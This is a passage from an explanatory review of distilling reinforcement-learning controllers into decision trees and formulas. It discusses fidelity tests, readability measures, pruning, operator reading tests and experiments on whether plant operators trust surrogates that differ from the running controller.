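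Dmitruka and Freivalds report no such baseline, but it would be interesting to run one. If action 147 puts lines on specified busbars, repeating it changes nothing, as de Jong and colleagues note of actions of this type. The constant policy would then rearrange one substation and make no further changes for three weeks. If it completed anywhere near 59 episodes, the main finding would be that substation 8 had a poor starting layout.

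Wang and colleagues recall a similar case from driving research, in which a small network matched the best offline scores of its time using only the car's own speed and acceleration, with no information about the road.

### The same actions from different inputs

Dmitruka and Freivalds also tested which inputs each policy relies on. They shuffled one input at a time across the recorded states and measured how much the policy's output worsened. The network depended most on how heavily line 11 was loaded. Both surrogates depended most on the busbar to which element 8 was connected. In general, the surrogates relied on the grid's topology where the network relied on line loading.

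They see the tree's reliance on topology as an advantage, since operators think about switching in those terms, but they warn that the tree may do badly when a familiar topology occurs with unfamiliar loads. Busbar positions also partly reflect the network's earlier actions, so the tree may be predicting the next action from the previous ones without picking up what prompted them.

Shuffling can mislead when inputs are correlated, as loading and topology surely are, so the contrast may be exaggerated. But Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, show that such differences can exist even when behaviour is identical. They trained several networks on the same optimal actions and used a model checker to find those that behaved identically in every state they could reach. The ranking of inputs differed among some of these networks.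 When conditions changed, combining the networks could work better than using any one of them, so they could not all still have been acting alike.

### Fifty successes and a swinging pole

Al-Tamari and Kadour's tree, from a master's seminar project, chattered but still succeeded in all 50 episodes, as its network did. However, the tree kept the pole swinging between two angles, a limit cycle like the tank's, while the network held the pole almost still.

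They put the swing at about 0.5 rad (29 degrees) either side of upright and describe this as within the failure limit of 0.209 rad (12 degrees). The two figures can't both be right, and the 0.5 rad is probably the mistake because all 50 episodes ran to the end.

They also conclude that the tree is stable, meaning that any bounded disturbance produces a bounded response. Simulations cannot prove this, because they cover only the disturbances that somebody tried. With the tank's tree, for example, the level stays within 0.25 m of the setpoint for ever if there is no extra inflow, but a bounded extra inflow of 0.6 makes it rise without limit. Even for the tested conditions, 50 successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of almost 6%, at 95% confidence.

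Al-Tamari and Kadour suggest smoothing the tree's output with a filter to reduce the chattering. A filter also delays the response, so the filtered tree would need its own tests.

### Tests to run alongside fidelity

When the surrogate will run the plant, fidelity is useful mainly for narrowing the candidates. Wang and colleagues cite research by Waymo, the driverless-car company, in which offline error correlated with closed-loop failures within one family of networks but not across families. If distillation is similar, fidelity may help an engineer choose between trees of different depths, but not between a tree and an equation.

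Engineers should then test the chosen surrogate in simulation, with disturbances as large as any expected in the plant and for long enough to reveal a slow drift. Besides the return, they should record the worst deviation, the time spent over each limit and how often the actuator reverses. They should run the same test on the existing controller, a constant action and the network with its randomness switched off. Where a good model of the plant exists, they can follow the simulation with a solver-based proof. For example, *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) checks that a controller always reaches its target within a set time.

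When the surrogate is used only to explain the network, fidelity matters much more, and it should be measured on the states the network visits, because the network still controls the system. The overall percentage agreement should appear next to the score of a constant action, with separate figures for rare and dangerous states. To check whether the tree acts for the same reasons as the network on the power grid, engineers could raise the loading on line 11 without changing the busbars, and see whether the tree's action changes when the network's does. The tree's 59 completed episodes would not count in its favour here, because the network it is supposed to explain completed only 37.

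## Whether people can read a surrogate and predict its actions

Researchers usually call a tree or a formula readable because of its form, without testing whether people can read it. Lipton's distinction between following one decision and grasping the whole model suggests two tests. To test the first, an engineer can give someone the tree and a state and ask for the action. To test the second, the engineer can take the tree away and ask how the controller behaves.

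The tank's four-leaf tree passes the first check easily, because two comparisons always lead to an action. But the valve will chatter once the level is back at 2.0 m, and no single leaf shows this. To predict it, the reader has to notice that the tree has no 50% setting, then picture the level drifting back and forth across the threshold.

Formulas have the same problem. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, print a linear policy for mountain car. It computes a score for each action from the car's position $x$ and velocity $v$, then takes the action with the highest score:

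| Action | Score |
|---|---|
| Push left | $0.969x-30.830v+0.575$ |
| Do nothing | $-0.205x+22.592v-0.630$ |
| Push right | $-0.763x+8.237v+0.054$ |

If the car is near the bottom of the valley, at $x=-0.5$, and moving right at 0.03, the scores are −0.83, 0.15 and 0.68, so the policy pushes right. A reader can work this out with a calculator, but has to subtract one formula from another to find the general rule. At $x=-0.5$, "push left" scores higher than "push right" when the velocity is below about −0.009, so the policy pushes roughly in the direction the car is already moving. That rule is more useful to an engineer than the nine numbers.

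### Measuring readability without people

Studies with people are expensive, and their results depend on who takes part, so Kohler and colleagues use two measurements that a computer can make. They use the time it takes to compute one action as a proxy for the effort of tracing one decision, and the policy's size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading all of it.

These measurements mean little unless every policy is written in the same way. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues found in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that trees with 64 tests took 236 microseconds per action in a standard software library but only 79 as plain Python programs. The 2025 study turns every policy into a plain Python program with each multiplication and comparison written out, as in the mountain-car example. Without this step, policies of the same kind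 scored almost the same however many parameters they had.

The study distilled trained networks from a public collection by plain copying, by DAgger and by VIPER's weighted version of DAgger. The surrogates were linear policies, ordinary trees, oblique trees (which test combinations of measurements) and very small networks, in 15 types and sizes altogether. This produced about 40,000 policies across 16 tasks, but about 35,000 of them were for simple control exercises and only 400 were for Atari games.

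Trees were more readable than small networks when judged by computing time, because each decision follows only one path through the tree. But a small network could be more readable than a tree with a similar number of parameters when judged by size. This fits Lipton's view that trees are not inherently readable.

Kohler and colleagues tested whether making a policy readable necessarily reduces its reward by running the best policy of each type on each task for 100 new episodes. The answer depends on the task. On the lunar lander, policies could become simpler up to a point without losing reward, and a small network gave the best balance between readability and reward. On Pong, a tree gave the best balance, and only policies that were readable enough could solve the game, perhaps because simpler policies generalise better. On Seaquest, a submarine game whose state has 180 numbers, none of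 the surrogates reached the score that counts as solving it.

The number of measurements in the state was the best predictor of how readable a good policy could be. It accounted for 81% of the predictive importance for computing time and 36% for size. This suggests that a good controller for a plant with hundreds of sensors may be hard to read, unless it needs only a few of them.

Kohler and colleagues support their two measurements by noting that they lead to the same conclusions as earlier user studies, which found trees easier to understand than equations. But those studies tested models that classify cases, and nobody has read the 40,000 policies. The measurements may rank broad types correctly and still be wrong about a particular controller. For example, a processor multiplies by 30.830 about as fast as by 2, but a person is slower with 30.830. Names are a bigger problem. If size means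 the length of the program's text, replacing `s[1]` with `velocity` makes the program longer, and so less readable by this measure.

### Cutting a tree down to size

*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* measures readability by the number of leaves and starts from trees with up to 1,024 of them. Its best method runs the tree, counts how often each node is visited, removes a batch of the least-visited nodes and runs the smaller tree. If the return is too low, it restores the batch and tries each half separately. It also merges neighbouring leaves that have the same action. The lowest acceptable return at step $i$ is

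$$R_{\min,i}=\min\bigl(\max(R_{i-1}-\Delta,\ \Phi),\ \Gamma\bigr)$$

where $R_{i-1}$ is the return of the previous tree, $\Delta$ is the largest drop allowed in one step, $\Phi$ is the lowest return allowed at any step, and $\Gamma$ is the original return minus $\Delta$. Suppose the original tree earns 200, $\Delta$ is 10 and $\Phi$ is 140. The first pruned tree has to earn at least 190. If it earns exactly that, the next has to earn 180, and so on down to 140. If a pruned tree gets lucky and earns 220, $\Gamma$ keeps the next requirement at 190 instead of 210.

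The table shows some of the steps on a lunar lander with continuous engine power.

| Leaves | Return | Share of the network's return |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 90% |
| 654 | 219.0 | 83% |
| 126 | 163.5 | 62% |
| 116 | 137.9 | 52% |
| 32 | 206.4 | 78% |
| 29 | 185.3 | 70% |

Removing 97% of the leaves lowered the tree's return by about 13%. The 32-leaf tree did better than the 126-leaf tree. Returns varied a lot between episodes (standard deviations of 91 to 164), so some of these differences may be noise. Anyone who picks the best-looking pruning step should retest it on new episodes. On cart-pole, pruning cut the tree from eight leaves to six with no loss, and most people could remember six leaves.

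For a plant, visit counts are a risky guide to which nodes can be pruned. A node may have few visits because it doesn't matter, or because it handles an emergency. The pruning method uses the return to distinguish the two, which works only if the emergency occurs during the test episodes. If the tank level never falls to 0.2 m in testing, the method can delete the branch for that level without lowering the measured return. Engineers should mark such branches as protected before pruning, even though this leaves a somewhat longer tree.

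*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* also acknowledges that nobody has tested whether the number of leaves in a tree reflects how well users can understand it. A larger tree that tests familiar quantities may be easier to read than a smaller one that tests obscure ones.

### Editing a tree program

Changing a controller to get an intended result takes more understanding than tracing one of its actions. INTERPRETER, a 2024 method by Kohler and colleagues, distils a network into a tree and writes it out as nested if-statements that a person can edit. Each if-statement tests either one measurement or the difference between two, such as the ball's height minus the paddle's.

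In Seaquest, the submarine is supposed to rescue divers, but the game rewards shooting enemies, and the agent had learned not to bring the divers up. The researchers added one line at the top of a 32-node program, telling the submarine to surface if it has a diver on board. The submarine then saved at least one diver in 98.5% of cases, up from 18.6%.

In Pong, one of the program's six tests used the opponent's height where it should have used the ball's. The two heights are almost perfectly correlated, so the fault did no harm in ordinary play. Replacing one variable name let the program also handle a version of the game in which the opponent stands still after returning the ball. Both edits worked without retraining. However, earlier research had already described both faults, so the researchers knew what to look for, unlike an engineer reading an unfamiliar controller.

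Another of their examples shows that a small, exact tree can still be hard to understand. They distilled a human expert's policy for fertilising maize, which applies 27, 35 and 54 units of fertiliser at 39, 45 and 80 days after planting. The tree has only five tests and reproduced the expert's actions with 100% accuracy. But its first test is whether the nitrogen figure minus the number of days since planting is below −17.5, and another subtracts the plants' biomass from the nitrogen figure. An agronomist confirmed that the tree relies on sensible inputs, but a farmer who read it would struggle to work out the three dates, which the expert could have given in one sentence.

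### Tests with people

Kohler and colleagues asked 19 machine-learning practitioners to rate Pong policies from INTERPRETER and three other methods. They judged how well they could see which inputs mattered, how the policy used them, and whether it acted for the right reasons. INTERPRETER scored highest on all three, ahead of a method that writes policies as logical rules. These ratings are opinions about readability, though, and people can find a program clear and still predict its actions wrongly.

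*Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) tested whether people could predict a surrogate's actions. The original network plays Ms. Pac-Man from screen images, which its first layers condense into 16 numbers. The method estimates how much each number contributes to the network's choices, then uses these estimates to find 36 states on the borders between actions. It fits a tree to the network's actions in those states.

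Thirty people trained in reinforcement learning received the tree and a game state, and had to work out which action the tree would take. They did this four times, and the researchers recorded their answers and response times. Afterwards they rated their trust in the tree from 1 to 5.

One path through the tree checks whether feature 12 is at most 14,173.283, feature 4 is at most 2,304.729 and feature 2 is at most 6,694.608, then ends at action 7. Nobody can say what these features stand for, which Qian and Zhao list as a limitation. Even a perfect score would therefore show only that people can compare pairs of numbers. The participants could not have judged whether action 7 was good or described the tree's overall behavior.

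Qian and Zhao conclude that their approach substantially improves human understanding of the agent. Their study can't support this, because every participant had the same tree. To measure an improvement, they would have needed a second group with no tree or a different kind of explanation.

Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, describe a study with the same design and 50 participants, and give the answers, times and trust ratings only as charts. The study is probably not independent confirmation, because its four questions don't fit the tree that they say the questions are based on. The printed questions give values only for features 2, 4 and 12, mostly in the thousands. That tree begins by testing feature 13 against 0.81, so a participant with only those three values could not have got past the first node. The questions do fit the earlier tree, which gives action 7 for the second question.

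Qian and colleagues do not say whether the 50 participants include the earlier 30. The two papers are best counted as one study of one tree, with 50 to 80 participants.

*ReShap* contains a better tree for a reading test, its lunar-lander surrogate, which tests physical quantities. One path checks the vertical velocity, then how fast the craft is rotating, then the vertical velocity again, and fires the main engine. This also takes three comparisons, but a reader can see that the engine is slowing the descent and can question the threshold. Qian and colleagues did not test this tree on people. They also print their trees only to a depth of three but report returns from the full trees, so someone who understood the printed tree perfectly would still not know everything the tested controller does.

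Describing a tree in prose doesn't make up for features that lack meaningful names. Qian and colleagues used a language model to explain one Ms. Pac-Man decision, and the explanation was that the agent chose action 7 because feature 13 was above its threshold while features 7 and 11 were below theirs. In the wind farm case, each term had a name, so a market expert could reject individual terms.

None of these studies tested plant operators, who know their process well but may never have seen a decision tree. The participants also didn't have to deal with an alarm or a second task. The prediction tests scored answers against the tree, not the network. One of the lunar-lander trees in *ReShap* agreed with its network in 78% of states, so a person who read it perfectly would still be wrong about the network in the other 22%.

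### A reading test for a control room

A test for operators should use the screens, names and units they work with. For the tank, operators could see the last ten minutes of level and demand and have 30 seconds to predict the valve's position one minute from now. They would answer half of the questions with the surrogate in front of them and half without it, to test whether they have learned how the controller behaves or can only look up its actions. For some questions, they should predict the level and the valve's position ten minutes ahead, because an operator who can trace single decisions may still fail to foresee chattering or a slow drift.

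As with fidelity, rare and dangerous states need extra test questions and a separate score. Otherwise, an operator who always answered "about 50%" would do well on the test.

Each prediction should have two scores, one against the surrogate and one against whichever controller runs the plant. If an operator predicts the surrogate correctly but the network wrongly, the surrogate doesn't match the network there. For a valve, the score should record the size of the error in percentage points and whether the operator predicted the wrong direction. Operators should also rate their confidence, because a confident wrong prediction is more dangerous than an admitted guess.

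Some of the surrogates should contain a deliberate fault, such as a threshold of 1.2 m instead of 2.0 m, and the operators should decide whether to put each one into service. Catching such faults is one of the main reasons for wanting a readable controller. Marton and colleagues found the flaw in their maze agent by reading its tree, but they had built the method themselves.

The test also needs a comparison without the surrogate, since experienced operators may already predict the controller well from having watched it. The test would need about 120 independent answers with the surrogate and 120 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 70% to 85% correct. Answers from the same person tend to be alike, so it would need more than that in practice. If eight operators each answered 30 questions both with and without the surrogate, they would give 240 answers under each condition,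 which a plant could collect over a few quiet shifts.

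## Whether operators trust a surrogate that differs from the running controller

An operator who can read a surrogate still has to decide how far to rely on it. That is harder when the network remains the running controller, because the surrogate's explanation may be for an action the network did not take.

### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Operators trust the tank's controller if they expect it to hold the level when something is at stake, and they rely on it if they leave it on automatic. An operator may distrust the controller but leave it on automatic because alarms elsewhere need attention, or trust it but work the valve by hand because switching the controller on takes too long.

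Relying too much on automation is called misuse. For example, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Rejecting capable automation is called disuse, and Lee and See give the example of paper-mill operators who refused automated controllers. Appropriate reliance means following a controller when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), which cites a similar definition, points out that explanations have often failed to produce appropriate reliance and have sometimes reduced it.

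A display that raises trust can therefore do harm. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) studied dermatologists who received advice from an AI system, some of it wrong. Those who trusted the system more were more likely to accept its correct advice, but less likely to keep their own correct judgement when the advice was wrong. Trust explained only 5.8% of the variation in how strongly they relied on the system, so a trust questionnaire is a poor substitute for observing how people use it.

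Lee and See argue that people's trust should match what the automation can do, and should apply to particular functions instead of the whole system. An operator of the tank might then leave the controller alone at normal demand but watch it closely during a surge.

### Three arrangements

If the surrogate runs the valve, it is the controller, so its explanation can't differ from what the controller does. Operators may still trust the surrogate too much or too little, but they only have to judge whether it controls the tank well.

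Suppose the network runs the valve and also reads an outlet flow meter that the surrogate doesn't use. Demand surges, and the network opens the valve to 80% before the level has moved much. The surrogate would have chosen 55%. A display that hides mismatches still explains the network's action with the surrogate's reason, that the level is slightly low. Operators may accept this, or they may notice that a slightly low level has never needed an 80% opening before.

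A display that shows mismatches would give both the controller's output and the surrogate's, and warn that the explanation doesn't fit. It still can't detect when the surrogate computes the same action in a different way.

### Seven mismatches a shift

Suppose the surrogate agrees with the network in 95% of decisions, where valve openings within five percentage points of each other count as agreement. With one decision every five minutes, a 12-hour shift has 144 decisions, and the two would disagree on about seven. If the disagreements occurred at random, only one shift in 1,600 would have none.

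Disagreements between a surrogate and the running controller probably cluster. Most recorded states come from normal running, so a surrogate usually fits worst in unusual conditions. A small tree makes this worse because its few leaves mostly cover common states. Consecutive decisions also resemble each other, so a surrogate that is wrong at 14:00 is likely to be wrong again at 14:05.

For example, the surrogate might agree with the controller 98% of the time during 11 quiet hours, when the level is steady, and 62% of the time during one hour of trouble. That means two or three mismatches in the 132 decisions made during the quiet hours, and four or five in the 12 made during the hour of trouble. The average agreement is still 95%, but operators mostly need explanations during the hour of trouble, when more than a third of the explanations are wrong.

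The disagreements between Deproost and colleagues' surrogates and the controllers clustered around the pit. In Farooq and Iqbal's drone team, however, few disagreements arose close to a collision, although the drones may rarely have come that close.

### A bad model with a good explanation

No published study appears to have tested how control-room staff respond to a surrogate that differs from the running controller. The closest experiments used classification models and participants who were not operators.

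In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) built a model that predicts whether a defendant released on bail will flee or commit another crime. They deliberately made it untrustworthy by having it use race and gender, which law students had said to leave out, and ignore previous jail terms and missed court dates, which the students had said to use. They then fitted three surrogates with almost the same fidelity but different inputs.

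Each of 41 law students saw either the model or one surrogate, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Surrogate with race, gender and court record | 98.9% | 10% |
| Surrogate with none of these | 97.3% | 70% |
| Surrogate with court record only | 98.2% | 88% |

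Each group had only about ten students, so the exact percentages mean little, but the gap is too large to be explained by a few unusual answers. The students' trust depended on which inputs the explanations showed, even though Lakkaraju and Bastani had warned them that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. Plant operators might also approve a network because its surrogate uses level and demand, when the network itself relies on other inputs.

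Lakkaraju and Bastani also prove that a surrogate can mislead in this way even with perfect fidelity, if two inputs always have the same value.

Six other participants could explore several explanations of the model, for instance by asking how it treats defendants of different races. Only one trusted it. The group was tiny, but the result suggests that letting people question a model protects them from misplaced trust better than one fixed summary does.

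### Accuracy and fidelity together

Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) varied the quality of the model as well as the explanation in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*. They recruited 327 people online, of whom 286 gave valid answers. Each person labelled 15 tweets as offensive or not, then labelled the same tweets again while seeing a classifier's answers.

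The classifiers were right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. Participants saw each tweet with no explanation, with the four words that had most influenced the classifier highlighted, or with four random words highlighted. Given only the influential words, the classifiers reproduced at least 97% of their original answers, compared with 64–74% given only the random words.

Papenmeier and colleagues measured trust with a questionnaire and by observing behaviour. The last column of the table gives the share of opportunities in which people switched from a correct label to the classifier's wrong one.

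| Classifier accuracy | Explanation | Stated trust | Followed its mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | None | 3.0 | 6% |
| 97% | Faithful | 2.7 | 36% |
| 97% | Random | 2.7 | 17% |
| 76% | None | 2.6 | 11% |
| 76% | Faithful | 2.6 | 12% |
| 76% | Random | 2.2 | 13% |
| 3% | None | 2.0 | 9% |
| 3% | Faithful | 1.9 | 7% |
| 3% | Random | 2.0 | 7% |

In Papenmeier and colleagues' experiment, a classifier's accuracy affected stated trust more than explanations did. Explanations never raised stated trust, and random explanations lowered it when the classifier was 76% accurate. A survey, *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* (2026), also found that trust was more closely tied to how accurate people believed a system to be than to how well they felt they understood it.

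People using the best classifier said they trusted it less when it came with faithful explanations, yet they followed its mistakes six times as often. The classifier made only about one mistake per participant, and Papenmeier and colleagues describe their behavioural measure as ambiguous and highly variable, so the 36% figure needs replicating. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a high-fidelity surrogate must improve reliance.

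Nobody was fooled by the classifier with 3% accuracy, whatever its explanation, but most of Lakkaraju and Bastani's law students accepted a bad model when its surrogate looked acceptable. This is probably because people could judge the tweets for themselves and see the classifier fail, while the students saw only a description of the model. Plant operators see every day how the controller handles normal demand, but they may never have seen it handle a stuck valve, so for emergencies they depend on the description.

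### Whether people notice a wrong explanation

Random words often look like nonsense. A surrogate's wrong reason usually sounds sensible, and operators may miss it.

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 200 people learned to predict how a simulated AI would classify charts of a changing quantity, which look rather like control-room trends. Highlighting was meant to show which part of each chart had decided the AI's answer. It overlapped the part that actually had by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group.

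People predicted 69% of the answers with fully correct highlighting, 54% with 70% overlap and 53% with 55% overlap. Guessing would give 50%. Yet about 40% of people in the two worst groups said they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those shown correct highlighting. So an operator saying that an explanation makes sense is weak evidence that it is true.

The result at 85% overlap was inconclusive. Even a clear result wouldn't transfer directly to a surrogate that agrees with the controller 95% of the time, because Baer and colleagues made every explanation slightly wrong, whereas a surrogate may match the controller for hours and then be completely wrong for an hour.

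*Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020) had people estimate ages with a model's help and found no significant loss of trust when the explanations were faulty. However, its estimates of the change in trust were too imprecise to rule out a sizable loss.

### What control rooms and engineers report

Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, used a setting closer to a real control room. Their 47 participants, whom they don't describe as plant operators, dealt with faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant. One group had only on-screen procedures. The other also had a box that showed the likely cause of the fault and a control setting calculated by reinforcement learning.

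The group with the box reacted faster, followed the prescribed settings more accurately and reported less workload. But it scored lower on situation awareness (knowing what is going on) and stabilised the plant less well overall. The paper's abstract says that awareness rose, but the comparison of the groups contradicts this. When alarms accumulated, people struggled to follow the suggested settings precisely. More information on the screen could cause the same difficulty if a mismatch appears during an upset.

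In *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022), one expert resolved seven problems on a simulated power grid, with and without recommendations from a neural network. For five of them, the expert rated the recommendations lower than the written procedures on every trust scale.

The expert distrusted the tool for practical reasons. It too readily recommended cutting off customers, a last resort that the expert never needed. It identified equipment by number, while operators know substations by name. Interpreting its advice took longer than solving the problem unaided. In one scenario, the expert disturbed the grid less with the tool than without it, even though the attempt with the tool came first, but the expert's trust stayed low. One expert's views may not represent those of other operators, but a fidelity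 score would not measure any of these problems.

In Chemical Processing's *AI Comes to Advanced Process Control* (2026), Brian Ashcraft of Dow says that operators have to switch off anything they can't explain, because they are responsible for keeping the plant safe. A guidebook from ITEA, a European research programme, likewise warns that process operators may hesitate to rely on AI they can't understand. Ashcraft also worries that less experienced operators will carry out a recommendation without asking what caused the problem.

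The same article describes two operators whose plants used advanced process control, which adjusts several loops together. When a belt broke on a cooling fan, one operator foresaw that the controller would respond to the rising temperature by cutting the feed, and adjusted the controller's model to hold the feed steady. The plant was back to normal within 20 minutes. The other operator could explain a cut in feed only by saying that the controller had done it. The two differed in how well they knew the controller, and the first had that knowledge without using a surrogate.

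These engineers and operators were discussing advisers and conventional controllers, not distilled surrogates. The closest to a stated reason for refusing a surrogate is the market expert's objection that terms in the wind farm's surrogate were hard to justify. More direct evidence may take a while, since *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes AI decision support in grid control rooms as still in its infancy. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) validates its learned policy for industrial air compressors by checking that the policy is physically plausible and respects the system's limits.

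### Would visible mismatches destroy trust?

There is good reason to expect that operators would lose trust in the controller. People often abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it outperforms them, according to research that *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo* (2026) reviews. Operators could take seven warnings a shift for seven mistakes, and those who follow Ashcraft's rule would switch the controller off, even though the network might have been right every time.

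Mismatches may instead teach operators where the surrogate fails. If every warning comes during a demand surge, operators can learn to ignore the surrogate during surges and use it the rest of the time. *Describe or Direct?* (2026) gives this some support. Its 20 participants used software that explained how to fix staff rosters. When the output was inaccurate, their trust fell, but they also stopped following the explanations blindly and began to treat them as a guide.

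Both expectations could therefore be correct, since trust could fall while reliance improves. A mismatch shows that the network and the surrogate differ, but not which of them is wrong. Operators may distrust the network and side with the surrogate because they can follow the surrogate's reasoning. In the demand surge, they would then cut the valve from 80% to 55% just as the tank needs the water.

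### An experiment that could decide

An experiment could split operators into four groups, each running the tank on a simulator. In the first three groups, the network controls the valve. The first group sees no surrogate, the second sees a surrogate but not where it differs from the network, and the third sees both the surrogate and the differences. In the fourth group, the surrogate controls the valve. Operators in all four groups can take manual control at any time and check the level on a separate gauge.

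The events should include cases where the network is right and the surrogate wrong, and the reverse.

| Event | If the network is in control | If the surrogate is in control |
|---|---|---|
| Demand rises at its usual hour | Leave it alone | Leave it alone |
| Demand surges, and only the network responds early enough | Leave it alone | Take over |
| The level sensor sticks below 2.0 m, so both would overfill the tank | Take over | Take over |
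| The flow meter sticks at a high reading, so only the network overfills the tank | Take over | Leave it alone |

The study would mainly measure how often operators take over when they should and how often they take over when they shouldn't. A single accuracy score would hide the difference, because an operator who always takes over gets half of these events right. The simulator should also record the time from the start of each fault to the takeover, the level at that moment, how far the level strays afterwards, and when the operator switches back to automatic. Operators should rate their trust in the network and in the surrogate separately.

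If seeing mismatches destroys operators' trust, the group that sees them will take over more often than the group with hidden mismatches, even when demand rises at its usual hour. If seeing mismatches instead helps operators learn when to take over, that group will do so more often when the flow meter sticks, but no more often during the normal rise or the surge. The stuck level sensor tests for a different danger, that an indicator showing agreement might reassure operators who would otherwise have checked the gauge. The network and the surrogate agree in that case because both receive the same bad reading.

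*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) uses two further measures that would be worth adding: how often people who were wrong switch to correct advice, and how often people who were right resist wrong advice. Both require knowing what the person thought before seeing the advice. A controller acts without operators first giving their own answer, so the experimenters would have to pause the simulator in a separate session and ask operators what valve opening they would choose.

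With 20 operators in each group and four versions of every event, each group would make 80 decisions per type of event. If those decisions were independent, the experiment would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct takeovers from 60% to 80%. As in the reading test, they wouldn't be independent, so the experiment would need more than 80 operators in total, probably from several plants. At 15 minutes per event, each operator would spend four hours on the simulator. Faults would be far more frequent than in a real plant, and operators who expect them will take over more readily, so the differences between groups would be more informative than the takeover rates.

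### Remedies for mismatch

Until somebody runs such an experiment, plants can reduce the risk in several ways.

The screen could show the network's and the surrogate's current actions and how long they have differed. To avoid constant warnings, the software could wait until the gap exceeds five percentage points for two decisions in a row, unless the tank is near a limit. The warning should be worded as "explanation does not apply", because "controller fault" would encourage operators to override a network that may be right. It probably belongs beside the explanation and not in the alarm list, because Abbas and colleagues' participants had trouble when alarms accumulated.

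The explanation could state its valid operating range, such as "tested for levels from 1.5 to 2.5 m and demand up to 120% of normal", and disappear outside that range. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Druce, Harradon and Tittle, 2021), users of a game-playing agent were shown how well it would do in situations similar to the current one, together with a written explanation. Their trust and acceptance rose, but this doesn't prove that they relied on the agent more appropriately. Separate limits for each measurement can also miss an unfamiliar combination, such as a high level that is falling very fast, so the software should also check how close the current state is to any recorded one.

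Engineers should refit the surrogate each time the network is retrained, because the network may then behave differently in states where the old surrogate was accurate. The plant's software should not display a surrogate fitted to another version of the network. Engineers should also repeat the agreement tests, especially for rare and dangerous states, and tell operators which rules have changed, because operators will have learned the old ones. A change in the plant can also make the surrogate inaccurate, even if the network stays the same. For example, a larger pump may take the tank into states that the original recording didn't cover.

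Running the surrogate as the controller removes the mismatch, but any performance the surrogate lacks is lost. On the wind farm, the lost savings would pay for a lot of operator training. For a home battery, where the loss was small, the simpler arrangement may be worth the lost savings.

As a compromise, the network could control the valve but only within five percentage points of the surrogate's output. The valve position in the explanation would then be off by at most that much, though the reason given could still be wrong. In the demand surge, the valve would open to 60% instead of 80%, so engineers would have to test this combined controller as a new one, starting with the surges.
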